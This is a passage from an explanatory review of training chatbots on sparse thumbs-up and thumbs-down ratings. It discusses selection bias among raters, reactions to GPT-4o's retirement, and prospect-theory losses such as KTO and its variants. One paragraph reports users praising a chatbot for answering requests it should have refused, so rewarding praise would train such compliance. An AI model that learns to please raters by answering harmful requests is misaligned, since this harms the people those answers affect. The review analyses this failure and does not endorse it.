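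Timing may therefore matter more than the reference point in deployed chatbots. A user who rates a message as soon as Claude drafts it is judging the text. After sending it and getting a bad reply, the same user would be rating the consequences. Most feedback comes too early to reflect them.

Differences between users could also explain part of the pattern. People who ask a chatbot to take their side may be more grateful than others for any answer, and those who want to be challenged may stop using it without leaving a rating. Sharma and colleagues point out that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked.

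They also tested whether the problem carries over to a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite a harmful answer, they generated 32 answers and used the reward model to select the best. The share of harmful answers selected changed little as the number of answers to choose from grew. A bias in raw thumbs ratings can therefore be weaker in the reward that trains a chatbot, although this reward model didn't eliminate harmful answers either.

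### Who clicks

All these findings depend on the few answers that people rate. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and these ratings came from 2% of the conversations.

A low rate of clicking would be harmless if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click. If they aren't, the ratings follow a simple formula:

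odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = odds that a user is satisfied × a/b

Here a is the probability that a satisfied user clicks, and b is the probability that a dissatisfied user does. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, or odds of 4 to 1. If a is 1% and b is 5%, the odds among users who click fall to 0.8 to 1, so only 44% of the ratings are thumbs-up. Loss aversion could make dissatisfied users click more, as described earlier, but so could the hope that someone will fix the problem.

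If satisfied users are one-fifth as likely to rate an answer as dissatisfied users, every answer's score falls by 1.6 on the log-odds scale. With k = 2, raising everyone's threshold by 0.8 would have the same effect. The ranking of answers doesn't change if this ratio is the same for all of them, but it can change if the ratio differs. For example, a rude answer and a dull one might each satisfy 80% of users, with 1% of those satisfied users rating it. If 5% of dissatisfied users rate the rude answer but only 1% rate the dull one, the thumbs-up rates will be 44% for the rude answer and 80% for the dull one.

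*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tries to estimate the true share of satisfied users from sparse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its method sorts conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of ratings. Each topic provides only two counts, the number of ratings and the number of thumbs-up, but there are three unknowns, which are the share of satisfied users and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. The method therefore assumes that satisfied users leave a rating about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with some room for variation.

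They tested the method on simulated clicks. They took answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10 and counted a 7 or more as satisfactory, which gave a true share of 62.5%. In their main test, the simulated users were up to ten times as likely to click when dissatisfied:

| Method | Estimated share of satisfactory answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the ratings | 26% | 36 points |
| Correction by topic only | 36% | 26 points |
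| Correction with the added assumption | 55% | 8 points |

The assumption clearly helped, but the 95% interval for the last estimate was still wide, from 38% to 72%. When the researchers varied the maximum imbalance in clicking from 1:1 to 30:1, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. They report in the abstract that the simple average was off by 25 to 43 points, but in their detailed results it was off by only 2.5 points when there was no imbalance. The corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points in that case, so the correction made the error larger.

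A developer would need to know roughly how much more often dissatisfied users click than satisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can estimate this from the feedback channel, but the split between thumbs-up and thumbs-down also depends on how many users are satisfied, so the ratings alone can't determine it. Suppose three-quarters of the ratings are thumbs-up. If dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones, 88% of all users are satisfied. If they are half as likely to click, only 60% are.

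A company could estimate selection bias by asking a random sample of users for a rating, making it easy to answer, and comparing these ratings with the voluntary ones. This would not reveal a moving threshold, because the random sample would have the same expectations as everyone else. The correction can't reveal one either. The simulated users applied the same cut-off of 7 to every answer, so the test contained no shifts in standards.

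The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with signs of potential harm became more common in Claude's feedback data during 2025, but they warn against attributing the increase to any particular model. As models improve, fewer users complain about basic failures, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. A reward model trained on each month's ratings would then learn from a different mix of users and tasks, even if nobody's standards had changed.

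### When a familiar model disappears

Replacing a chatbot that people know well is close to a natural experiment on reference points. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-5 became the default model 451 days after GPT-4o's release. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

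Many users judged GPT-5 against the model they had lost. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by someone who had used GPT-4o to critique fiction and admired how it noticed symbolism without being asked. The same person complained that GPT-5 had pretended to read a story. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in English and Japanese, some of which describe the change as losing a friend. Others were more measured. One commenter found GPT-5 sometimes better than its predecessor and sometimes worse than competitors.

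These comments show that people judge a new model against a familiar one, but not that doing so changed anyone's rating of a given answer. GPT-5 may have been worse at what these users wanted, in which case they would have disliked it even if they had never seen GPT-4o. Some were also angry that OpenAI had removed a model without asking them. People who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

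*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative app-store reviews of a chatbot to the app version current at the time. Ratings fluctuated between versions, and reviewers often compared a new version with earlier ones. But the versions also differed in content filters, advertising and login problems, which would also annoy new users, who have no earlier version to compare. Because the dataset contains only negative reviews, it can't show what share of all users became less satisfied.

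The return of GPT-4o offers a better test, because the same model was available before and after people had tried its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI could compare the thumbs ratings that the same users gave GPT-4o in July and after its return in August, for similar requests. If GPT-5 disappointed them, a contrast effect should lead them to give GPT-4o more thumbs-up in August. The comparison would have to exclude people who joined the protest, because they might press thumbs-up to support their cause. The result would apply only to people who went back to GPT-4o, because the others would not have rated it again.

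### Whether user feedback is too noisy to use

Bias aside, researchers disagree about whether users' reactions are reliable enough to train on. Han and colleagues tested part of this question by discarding one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons. They labelled the remaining answer 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This suggests that developers lose little by having single labels instead of pairs. But the labels came from annotators who had seen both answers, so they didn't reflect the selection effects or shifting standards in real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

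*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines the feedback people write in reply to a chatbot, such as "Great job!" or a request to correct a mistake, in two large collections of conversations. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for answering a request it should have refused, apparently to encourage it to go further. A company that rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward its chatbot for answering some requests it should refuse.

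Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, to produce more answers like those users had praised and fewer like those they had criticised. Mistral-7B improved on most tests. Vicuna-7B scored about the same on a set of short questions (6.1 out of 10 before and after) but worse on harder questions from real conversations, where its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the feedback.

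This noise may come mainly from the automatic labelling rather than from users. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify each message in thousands of conversations as praise, criticism or neither, but it was right only 55% of the time on 108 conversations they had labelled by hand. A thumbs rating doesn't have to be inferred from text, although it has the other weaknesses described above.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of measuring its value is at fault. They inserted a known error into answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a piece of code. Then they asked a model to improve each answer, with or without feedback about the error. They repeated the test with criticisms that real users had written. The share of problems that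 each model fixed was:

| Model and feedback | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, inserted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real criticisms | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real criticisms | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which answer was better. For the large model, the judge chose the corrected answer in 55% of cases with inserted errors but only 34% of cases with real criticisms. The judge tended to overlook the correction and reward improvements in style. Liu and colleagues relied on AI judges and a reward model to measure progress, so they may have missed some real gains.

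The reply is most convincing for the inserted errors, where the researchers knew what was wrong. With real criticisms, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user had asked, which clearly favors a model that was given the request. Human annotators also agreed poorly with the automatic check on these criticisms (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out praise and did not train any models, so they haven't shown that feedback improves a chatbot's answers to other people.

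The two papers are therefore less opposed than their titles suggest. A user's complaint can help a model correct a particular answer and still be a poor guide to how the model should behave in general. Both papers also study written feedback, which, unlike a thumbs-down, lets users explain what is wrong.

One of the tests in the reply does resemble a thumbs-down. In 400 cases for each model, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. The large model then fixed 3 percentage points more errors than it did without feedback, and the small model fixed 10 points more. When the feedback explained how to fix the error, the gains were 9 and 32 points. A single bit of negative feedback therefore has some value when it is accurate, as it always was in this test because every answer contained an error. A user whose standards have risen may give a thumbs-down to an answer with nothing wrong in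 it, and the experiment did not test how a model responds in that case.

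## Training losses built on prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, lets a developer with a large set of thumbs ratings train a language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. Its loss is modelled on prospect theory and has a reference point and separate weights for good and bad outcomes. Because the formula takes its reference point from the language model and not from the rater, its structure doesn't imply that KTO corrects for raters' shifting thresholds or that its success shows raters are loss-averse.

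### How KTO works

KTO uses two copies of a language model. The reference model stays frozen, while training changes the new model. The reward of an answer is the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write it:

r(x, y) = log(new model's probability of y given x / reference model's probability of y given x)

A reward of 0 means training has not changed the answer's probability. A reward of 5 means the new model is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the answer.

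The reference point z₀ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart they are:

z₀ = average of r(x, y′) over the answers y′ that the new model writes

The reference point is zero when the models are identical and grows as they become more different. An answer counts as a gain if its reward is higher than the average reward of the new model's own answers.

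KTO then converts the distance from the reference point into a value:

v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is thumbs-up

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is thumbs-down

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The loss for each example is its weight minus its value, so training raises the probability of thumbs-up answers and lowers that of thumbs-down answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the S-shaped logistic function σ because the exponent in the original value function made training numerically unstable.

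Computing z₀ exactly would be slow because the new model would have to keep generating answers. KTO instead estimates it within each small batch of training examples by pairing each prompt with the answer to a different prompt. In a batch with a spreadsheet question, a recipe request and a cover letter request, it pairs the spreadsheet question with the recipe, the recipe request with the cover letter, and the cover letter request with the spreadsheet formula. If the log-ratios for these pairs are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.7, their average, 0.4, becomes the reference point for the whole batch. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero. Correctly matched pairs would be less suitable because datasets often contain deliberately good or bad answers, whose rewards are unusually high or low.

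### A worked example

Suppose β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights are 1. Training has made one answer with a thumbs-up more likely and one with a thumbs-down less likely:

| Label | Reward r | Input to σ | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 5 | 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Thumbs-down | −4 | 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Both losses were 0.5 at the start, when the models were identical and all rewards were zero. If the new model raised the good answer's reward to 8 by crude means that also raised z₀ to 5, the distance would still be 3 and the loss on that answer still 0.43. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this forces the model to learn what specifically makes an answer desirable.

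The reference point never changes the direction of training, however. The formula for the update is the label's direction multiplied by

λ × β × σ(β(r − z₀)) × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

A thumbs-down always pushes an answer's probability down. The reference point z₀ affects only the strength of this push, which is greatest when r equals z₀.

### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss is

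−log σ(β(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)))

The experiments compared KTO with DPO by training Pythia and Llama models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to test prompts against good answers from the test data. KTO and DPO performed about equally well when the models had first learned to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Without that step, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference.

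People also judged answers from two versions of Mistral-7B on 214 prompts. They preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model.

KTO also needed few positive examples. The researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers for Llama-7B and still got better results than with DPO. To make up for the imbalance, they raised λ_D to 13.33 and left λ_U at 1.

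They then changed parts of the loss, using a relative of Mistral-7B and a dataset called UltraFeedback. The table gives percentage scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Method | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| No reference point (z₀ = 0) | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Logarithm of σ as the value function | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| Straight line as the value function | 6.1 | 42.0 |
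| Undesirable answers count double (λ_D = 0.5) | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| Desirable answers count double (λ_D = 2) | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score by 3.6 points on BBH and 4.0 on GSM8K. The GSM8K scores in this comparison are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 problems. If so, the 4-point drop is only eight problems and could easily be chance. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to ordinary requests, the win rate barely changed (12.5% with the reference point and 12.1% without). The shape of the value function seems to matter more than the reference point, z₀.

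### A model's reference point and a person's

KTO's reference point has little in common with the one that might influence a rater:

| | In KTO | In a rater |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How much training has changed the probability of typical answers | The quality the rater expected or has just seen |
| When it applies | During training, perhaps months after the rating | At the moment of rating |
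| Who shares it | All examples in a batch | One person at one time |
| What it affects | How strongly a label counts | Which label the rater gives |

Suppose the data contain the spreadsheet formula from the first section twice, with a thumbs-up from the relieved user and a thumbs-down from the disappointed one. Both copies have the same reward because the prompt and answer are the same, and in the same batch they also have the same z₀. With equal weights, their updates are equal and opposite, so they cancel. No value of z₀ would reveal that both users saw an answer of the same quality.

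Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the reference point differs from human perception. They argue that bias from using mismatched pairs is not a concern because a person's reference point would be biased too, since people would overweight outputs they had recently rated, even ones unrelated to the current prompt. But the two biases needn't run in the same direction. The other answers in a training batch usually come from other people's conversations, and the rater whose label KTO is processing may never have seen any of them.

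KTO's outcomes also differ from those in prospect theory, which are things a person receives, such as $10. In KTO, the outcome is a log-ratio between two models' probabilities, which no rater sees. The same text can go from a "loss" to a "gain" during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues say the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and leave finding the right function and reference point to future research.

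### Weights that are not loss aversion

In prospect theory, λ makes the value function steeper below the reference point than above it. KTO's value function is equally steep just above and just below its reference point, z₀. Its weights depend on the label, so λ_D, the weight for answers with a thumbs-up, applies even when the answer's reward is below z₀. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" suggests that a later version could give such an answer a higher weight, which would be closer to loss aversion.

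The weights also don't come from measurements of people. Both are 1 by default, and the researchers advise developers to choose them so that

(λ_D × number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples)

is between 1 and 1.5. After adjusting for the number of examples, this gives desirable answers equal or greater weight, the opposite of loss aversion. The researchers suggest that on most benchmarks, producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones, and that the reverse may hold for tasks such as preventing toxic output. In the experiment with UltraFeedback, the setting closest to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 was the one in which undesirable answers counted double. It cut the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5.

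That drop is also not evidence against loss aversion in people, because whether a weight helps a model solve reasoning problems has no clear connection to how someone feels about a disappointing answer.

The training labels are another reason that KTO's success can't show that it removes a bias in human ratings. Most of the data consisted of pairwise comparisons, which the researchers split into single examples by labeling the preferred answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. They call this a naive assumption, since both answers in a pair may be good, or both bad. A rater's general strictness mostly cancels out in a comparison, so these labels would contain little of the shift in thresholds that might affect real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The tests without z₀ used UltraFeedback, whose preferences are synthetic.

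The broader theory has the same limitation. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of "human-aware losses", which apply a value function that never decreases to the difference between an answer's reward and some average reward. They prove that DPO and PPO-Clip, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, belong to this family. In their experiments, methods in the family matched or beat two methods outside it, although the differences were significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. But the definition doesn't require loss aversion, and DPO's "reference point" is the reward of the rejected answer. The researchers chose the term "human-aware" by analogy with "hardware-aware" software and say they don't mean that a simple loss function fully captures human behaviour.

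### Majority labels and class balance

KTO's weights could still reduce one effect of a moving threshold, although nobody designed them to. Suppose a share p of the ratings of an answer are thumbs-up. From the update formula, KTO raises the answer's probability if

p × λ_D > (1 − p) × λ_U

With equal weights, the break-even point is 50%. A classifier trained with binary cross-entropy, as at Meta, would learn to match an answer's thumbs-up rate, whereas KTO keeps raising or lowering the answer's probability, depending on the majority rating, with weaker and weaker updates. A small shift in raters' standards can therefore reverse the direction of training for an answer whose thumbs-up rate is close to 50%.

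In the earlier example, demanding raters gave answer A a thumbs-up 40% of the time and answer B 20%, while lenient raters gave them 83% and 65%. With equal weights, KTO would lower the probability of both answers if it used only the demanding raters' labels and raise both if it used only the lenient raters' labels. With the demanding raters' labels, it would initially push B's probability down three times as hard as A's, so A would still become more likely relative to B.

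Suppose the developer chooses the weights so that the thumbs-up count as much in total as the thumbs-down. The break-even point then equals the overall thumbs-up rate, which is 30% for the demanding raters and 74% for the lenient ones. KTO would raise A and lower B in both cases. Balancing the classes therefore offsets a change in strictness that affects all answers about equally.

Balancing the weights doesn't help when raters' strictness depends on the answer. If only demanding raters judge A and only lenient raters judge B, A gets a thumbs-up 40% of the time and B 65%, for an average of 52.5%. KTO would then make A, the better answer, less likely and B more likely, with or without balanced weights.

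### Why KTO might tolerate bad labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons for KTO's success. One is that it nearly ignores examples with extreme rewards. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 50 above z₀ gets an update only 3% as strong as one whose reward equals z₀. If a rater gave such an answer a thumbs-down even though the new model strongly favours it, the label may be a mistake, and KTO hardly learns from it.

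This could filter out some labels caused by a shifted reference point. A user who has just read five superb answers might reject an excellent one. If the model has already learned from many other ratings that this kind of answer is good, the thumbs-down will have little effect.

KTO probably doesn't filter out most labels that change because of a moving threshold. A modest shift mainly changes the labels of middling answers, and training is unlikely to give those answers extreme rewards. An answer whose reward is 5 above z₀ still gets 94% of the maximum update. At the start of training, KTO can't filter out any labels, because every reward is zero and every label affects the update equally, apart from its weight.

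The filter could also preserve a bias. If most users are used to citations and reject answers without them, the new model learns to avoid uncited answers. A correct thumbs-up for a good uncited answer would then contradict the model, and KTO would give it little weight. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" acknowledges a related danger, that KTO may ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn, and recommends a lower β and more passes through the data in that case.

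"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also proves a result about raters who contradict one another. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and β is 0.1, ideal DPO training multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write B, the trained model is still more likely to write B. KTO with equal weights keeps increasing the odds of A. This helps if the majority is right, but KTO also keeps reinforcing the preference if the 60% prefer A only because of what they had seen before.

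The other theoretical reason is that a model can predict people's preferences correctly without capturing how much they value the answers. Suppose two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, the reference point is 2, and β is 1. Their values are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27. Adding 4 to both rewards raises the values to 0.99 and 0.95, but the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer stays at 88% because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

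The proof requires the reference point to stay at 2 when the rewards rise. In the general definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average of rewards, so adding 4 to every reward would raise the reference point to 6 and leave the values unchanged. People's reference points may also rise if they get used to better answers. The theorem is therefore a good argument that comparisons leave out information about value, but it doesn't show that KTO recovers that information.

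### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues argue that KTO's reference point, z₀, can hinder training. KTO keeps z₀ at or above zero, but the average reward of the answers in the data usually has to become negative as the new model moves away from the reference model. Keeping that average near zero would hold the new model too close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO, z₀ fell to zero early and stayed there.

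Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected this in cases where the model has already learned to imitate the desirable answers. They say that z₀ then quickly approaches zero and developers can skip estimating it. Jung and colleagues had first trained their models to imitate the preferred answers. The two teams disagree about whether the collapse is harmful, but a reference point that is always zero does not change with anyone's expectations.

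Binary Classifier Optimization replaces z₀ with the shift δ, the midpoint between the average rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers, and it uses the logarithm of σ. This changes how much a surprising label counts. For an answer with a thumbs-down and β = 0.1, the strength of the update, leaving out a shared factor of β, is:

| Reward minus reference point | KTO | Binary Classifier Optimization |
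|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

KTO discounts a thumbs-down on an answer that the model strongly favours, while Binary Classifier Optimization gives it nearly the maximum weight. Jung and colleagues consider the heavier weighting fairer to all the data. It works better than discounting if the thumbs-down reflects a real fault in the answer, but worse if the user's standards had temporarily risen.

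In the paper's tests, Binary Classifier Optimization generally beat KTO and roughly matched DPO on data from pairwise comparisons. On data with helpfulness scores, it also beat DPO for all four models. On Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 31.4 with Binary Classifier Optimization, 29.5 with DPO and 27.8 with KTO, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

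The comparison may be unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, but Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times the rate for DPO. Only 39% of the examples in the data with helpfulness scores were thumbs-up, and Jung and colleagues say they set λ_U to 1.58 to correct the imbalance. λ_U may be a misprint for λ_D, but if not, this made the imbalance worse, because λ_U weights the thumbs-down examples. Jung and colleagues also note that their evaluation lacked a real-world benchmark with binary annotations.

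The shift δ can respond to raters' strictness, but only roughly. Suppose answer quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the model's rewards match it. If raters approve everything above 4, the average quality is 7 for thumbs-up answers and 2 for thumbs-down answers, so δ is 4.5. If they approve only answers above 8, the averages are 9 and 4 and δ is 6.5, so raising the threshold by 4 points raises δ by only 2.

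### Humanline and a moving reference model

KTO uses prospect theory's value function but leaves out its account of how people perceive probabilities. For example, a person offered a gamble with a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100 might treat these chances as 50% and 30%, giving too much weight to the extreme outcome. The KTO paper set this aside because people never see the full range of a model's possible answers. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) includes probability distortion and assumes that it has the same shape for text as for money.

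The method changes an existing loss, such as KTO or DPO, in two ways. It regularly replaces the reference model with the previous training step's version of the model being trained, and it limits the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token. In the main setting, this ratio must stay between 0.22 and 4.48.

These changes help when a developer trains on a fixed set of answers (offline training) instead of having the model write new ones for scoring as it learns (online training). Online training usually works better but takes longer. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, online versions of KTO, DPO and a third method had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. With the two changes, offline training did about as well as online. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model.

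Liu and colleagues justify those updates by saying that the standard for judging a model changes as the model improves. In their method, the standard rises with each training step, so it doesn't track the expectations of a rater who judged an answer months earlier and never saw the intermediate models. The preference data for these tests also used scores from a reward model, so no rater's expectations entered the experiment directly.

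The results on mathematics make a psychological explanation less convincing. With the same changes, a small Qwen model trained on new answers collected 64 times less often still solved 59.3% of test problems, the same as with constant sampling. The reward depended on correctness and formatting, which software can check without a human judge. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might still matter because the model reasons in language. They also acknowledge that prospect theory may not extend to text, and say that measuring people's perceptions across so many possible outputs is intractable. It seems simpler to suppose that comparing the new model with a recent copy of itself helps training for technical reasons.

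### KTO without human raters

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, adapted KTO to maths problems, with one label for the final answer and one for each step of reasoning. A program checked the final answers and a Llama model judged the steps. Accuracy on 500 problems rose from 53.4% to 63.2%. No human gave the labels, so this improvement can't depend on a match between the loss and raters' psychology.

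In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to programming. They split programs into functions, tested each function, and used the results as binary labels. Their method outperformed ordinary KTO, mainly on the hardest benchmarks.

They also replaced the tests with an AI judge, which is the closest test here of whether KTO can cope with an overly strict rater. The judge agreed moderately well with the tests but wrongly failed too many functions, and models trained on its labels performed worse. KTO's tendency to discount surprising labels did not prevent the drop in performance. The experiment shows that labels with a consistent negative bias can harm a method in the KTO family. It doesn't show how much harm a shifted reference point would do, because the judge's errors came from misjudging code rather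 than from high expectations.

The reference point has changed its meaning in some of this work, and one chosen purely for statistical reasons can also work well. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it from left to right. Calculating KTO's reference point, z₀, takes too much computation for such models, so they used the average reward of the answers in each batch. They chose this average because it reduces random variation in training, and they prove that no other single baseline for the batch reduces it more. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original about 66% of the time on one dataset and 62% on another.

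### Estimating a rater's own bias

KTO, Binary Classifier Optimization, Humanline and these later versions all calculate their reference points from models and batches of data. None of them uses the rater's earlier items or expectations.

*BA-DPO* (2026) comes closer by estimating a separate bias for each annotator from pairwise comparisons. The bias is a preference for some attribute of an answer. If the attribute were bullet points, for example, the log-odds that annotator k chooses a version with bullet points over an otherwise identical version without them would be

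a + θ_k

Here a is the new model's own tilt towards bullet points, relative to the reference model, and θ_k is the annotator's bias.

The labels can't fully separate the model's tilt from the annotators' biases. Suppose three annotators have log-odds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The model's tilt could be 0 and their biases 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, or the tilt could be 0.5 and their biases −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The data show how the annotators differ from one another but not how biased they are as a group. *BA-DPO* resolves this ambiguity by using the reference model as an anchor. A developer could instead set a requirement for the outputs, such as how often they should contain bullet points. Thumbs ratings have a similar ambiguity between an answer's quality and the rater's threshold.

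An annotator's bias towards an attribute also differs from a threshold for approval. Each annotator has a single θ_k for each attribute, so the method can't represent a person who would accept a spreadsheet formula after five bad answers but reject the same formula after five good ones.

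## Tests of ways to reduce the distortion

A developer who suspects that raters' thresholds move can change how people give ratings, how a reward model learns from those ratings, or who does the rating. Much of the evidence comes from simulated labels or AI judges, so it is more useful for assessing whether a method can work than for estimating how much it would help with real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

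### Changing how people give ratings

The easiest remedy is to show each annotator the items in a separate random order. *LLMAdBench* (2026), for example, collects people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, and its 12 annotators compared pairs of answers in shuffled order. The interface also randomised which answer appeared on the left. The same product or company could not be advertised in two consecutive questions. That rule may weaken the contrast effect, since Radbruch and Schiprowski found a stronger effect between similar candidates, but the benchmark was not designed to test this.

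Shuffling turns the influence of neighbouring items into noise but doesn't correct a standard that all annotators share. Checking whether annotators agree doesn't help either because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, such checks don't detect a bias that raters share.

Warm-up items help annotators who don't yet know the range of quality. In experiments by Toker and colleagues, three well-chosen reviews at the start cut the avoidable error by 19%. But warm-ups only give annotators a common starting point. The developer still has to choose it, and warm-ups taken from a weak model could make all the annotators lenient.

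A developer can measure how far annotators' standard has moved by hiding the same anchor answers in every batch. If the anchors got 60% thumbs-up in January and 50% in June, the standard rose by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, and the developer can add 0.41 to June's log-odds scores before comparing them with January's. In the study of AI-generated research ideas, the apparent improvement disappeared after a correction for drift based on the same logic. The correction assumes that the standard moved equally for all answers.

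Showing raters anchors as labelled examples is riskier, because the examples can shift the standard raters apply. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an AI judge's scores for unrelated answers shifted after the researchers added a single example of a 4-point answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into the data, such as repeating items in a later session or in different words. They would exclude or downweight ratings where the annotator seems to have no preference, but keep those that reflect a weak one. They also cite survey research in which offering a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, so a "no opinion" button might prevent some ratings that have no preference behind them.

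However, hidden repeats can fail to reveal a moving threshold. Suppose an annotator gives an answer a thumbs-up 50% of the time after strong answers and 60% of the time after weak ones. Two ratings, one from each situation, will differ 50% of the time, just as often as two ratings after strong answers. To find the shift, the developer has to record what preceded each copy and check the direction in which labels changed.

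Keeping the share of bad answers steady addresses prevalence-induced concept change. When the share of blue dots stayed constant, the students in Levari and colleagues' study did not widen their category of blue. If a new model produces 10% bad answers and the old one produced 30%, a developer would have to add 286 known bad answers to every 1,000 new ones to restore the old share. This raises the labelling bill by 29%, but the developer can also use the added answers to measure how many faults annotators miss. Keeping the share steady does not remove the effect of contrast between neighbouring items.

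Feedback on accuracy is less promising for thumbs ratings. In the dot experiments, it replaced one shift with the opposite shift. It also requires correct answers, which thumbs ratings usually lack, unlike labels such as "contains a factual error".

Pairwise comparison removes a threshold that both answers share, and the experts on Chinese paintings agreed more when they made comparisons. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough.

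### Training people to fit the model

A developer could train people to answer as the preference model assumes, instead of adapting the model to people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a delivery game on a grid. A vehicle loses a point for each move, and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then chose between pairs of short routes.

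Participants can sensibly choose between clips in at least two ways. They can compare partial return, which is the total points earned during the clip, or regret, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A route that collects a coin but leads away from the goal can be better on partial return and worse on regret. Regret also depends on a reference point, but that point is the best available play, which doesn't change with what the participant saw earlier.

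The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other:

| Intervention | People per group | Did choices move towards the intended rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each route's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach people to calculate the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules |
| Teach the rule in one game, then test in another | 10 | Only for partial return |
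| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Significantly only for partial return |

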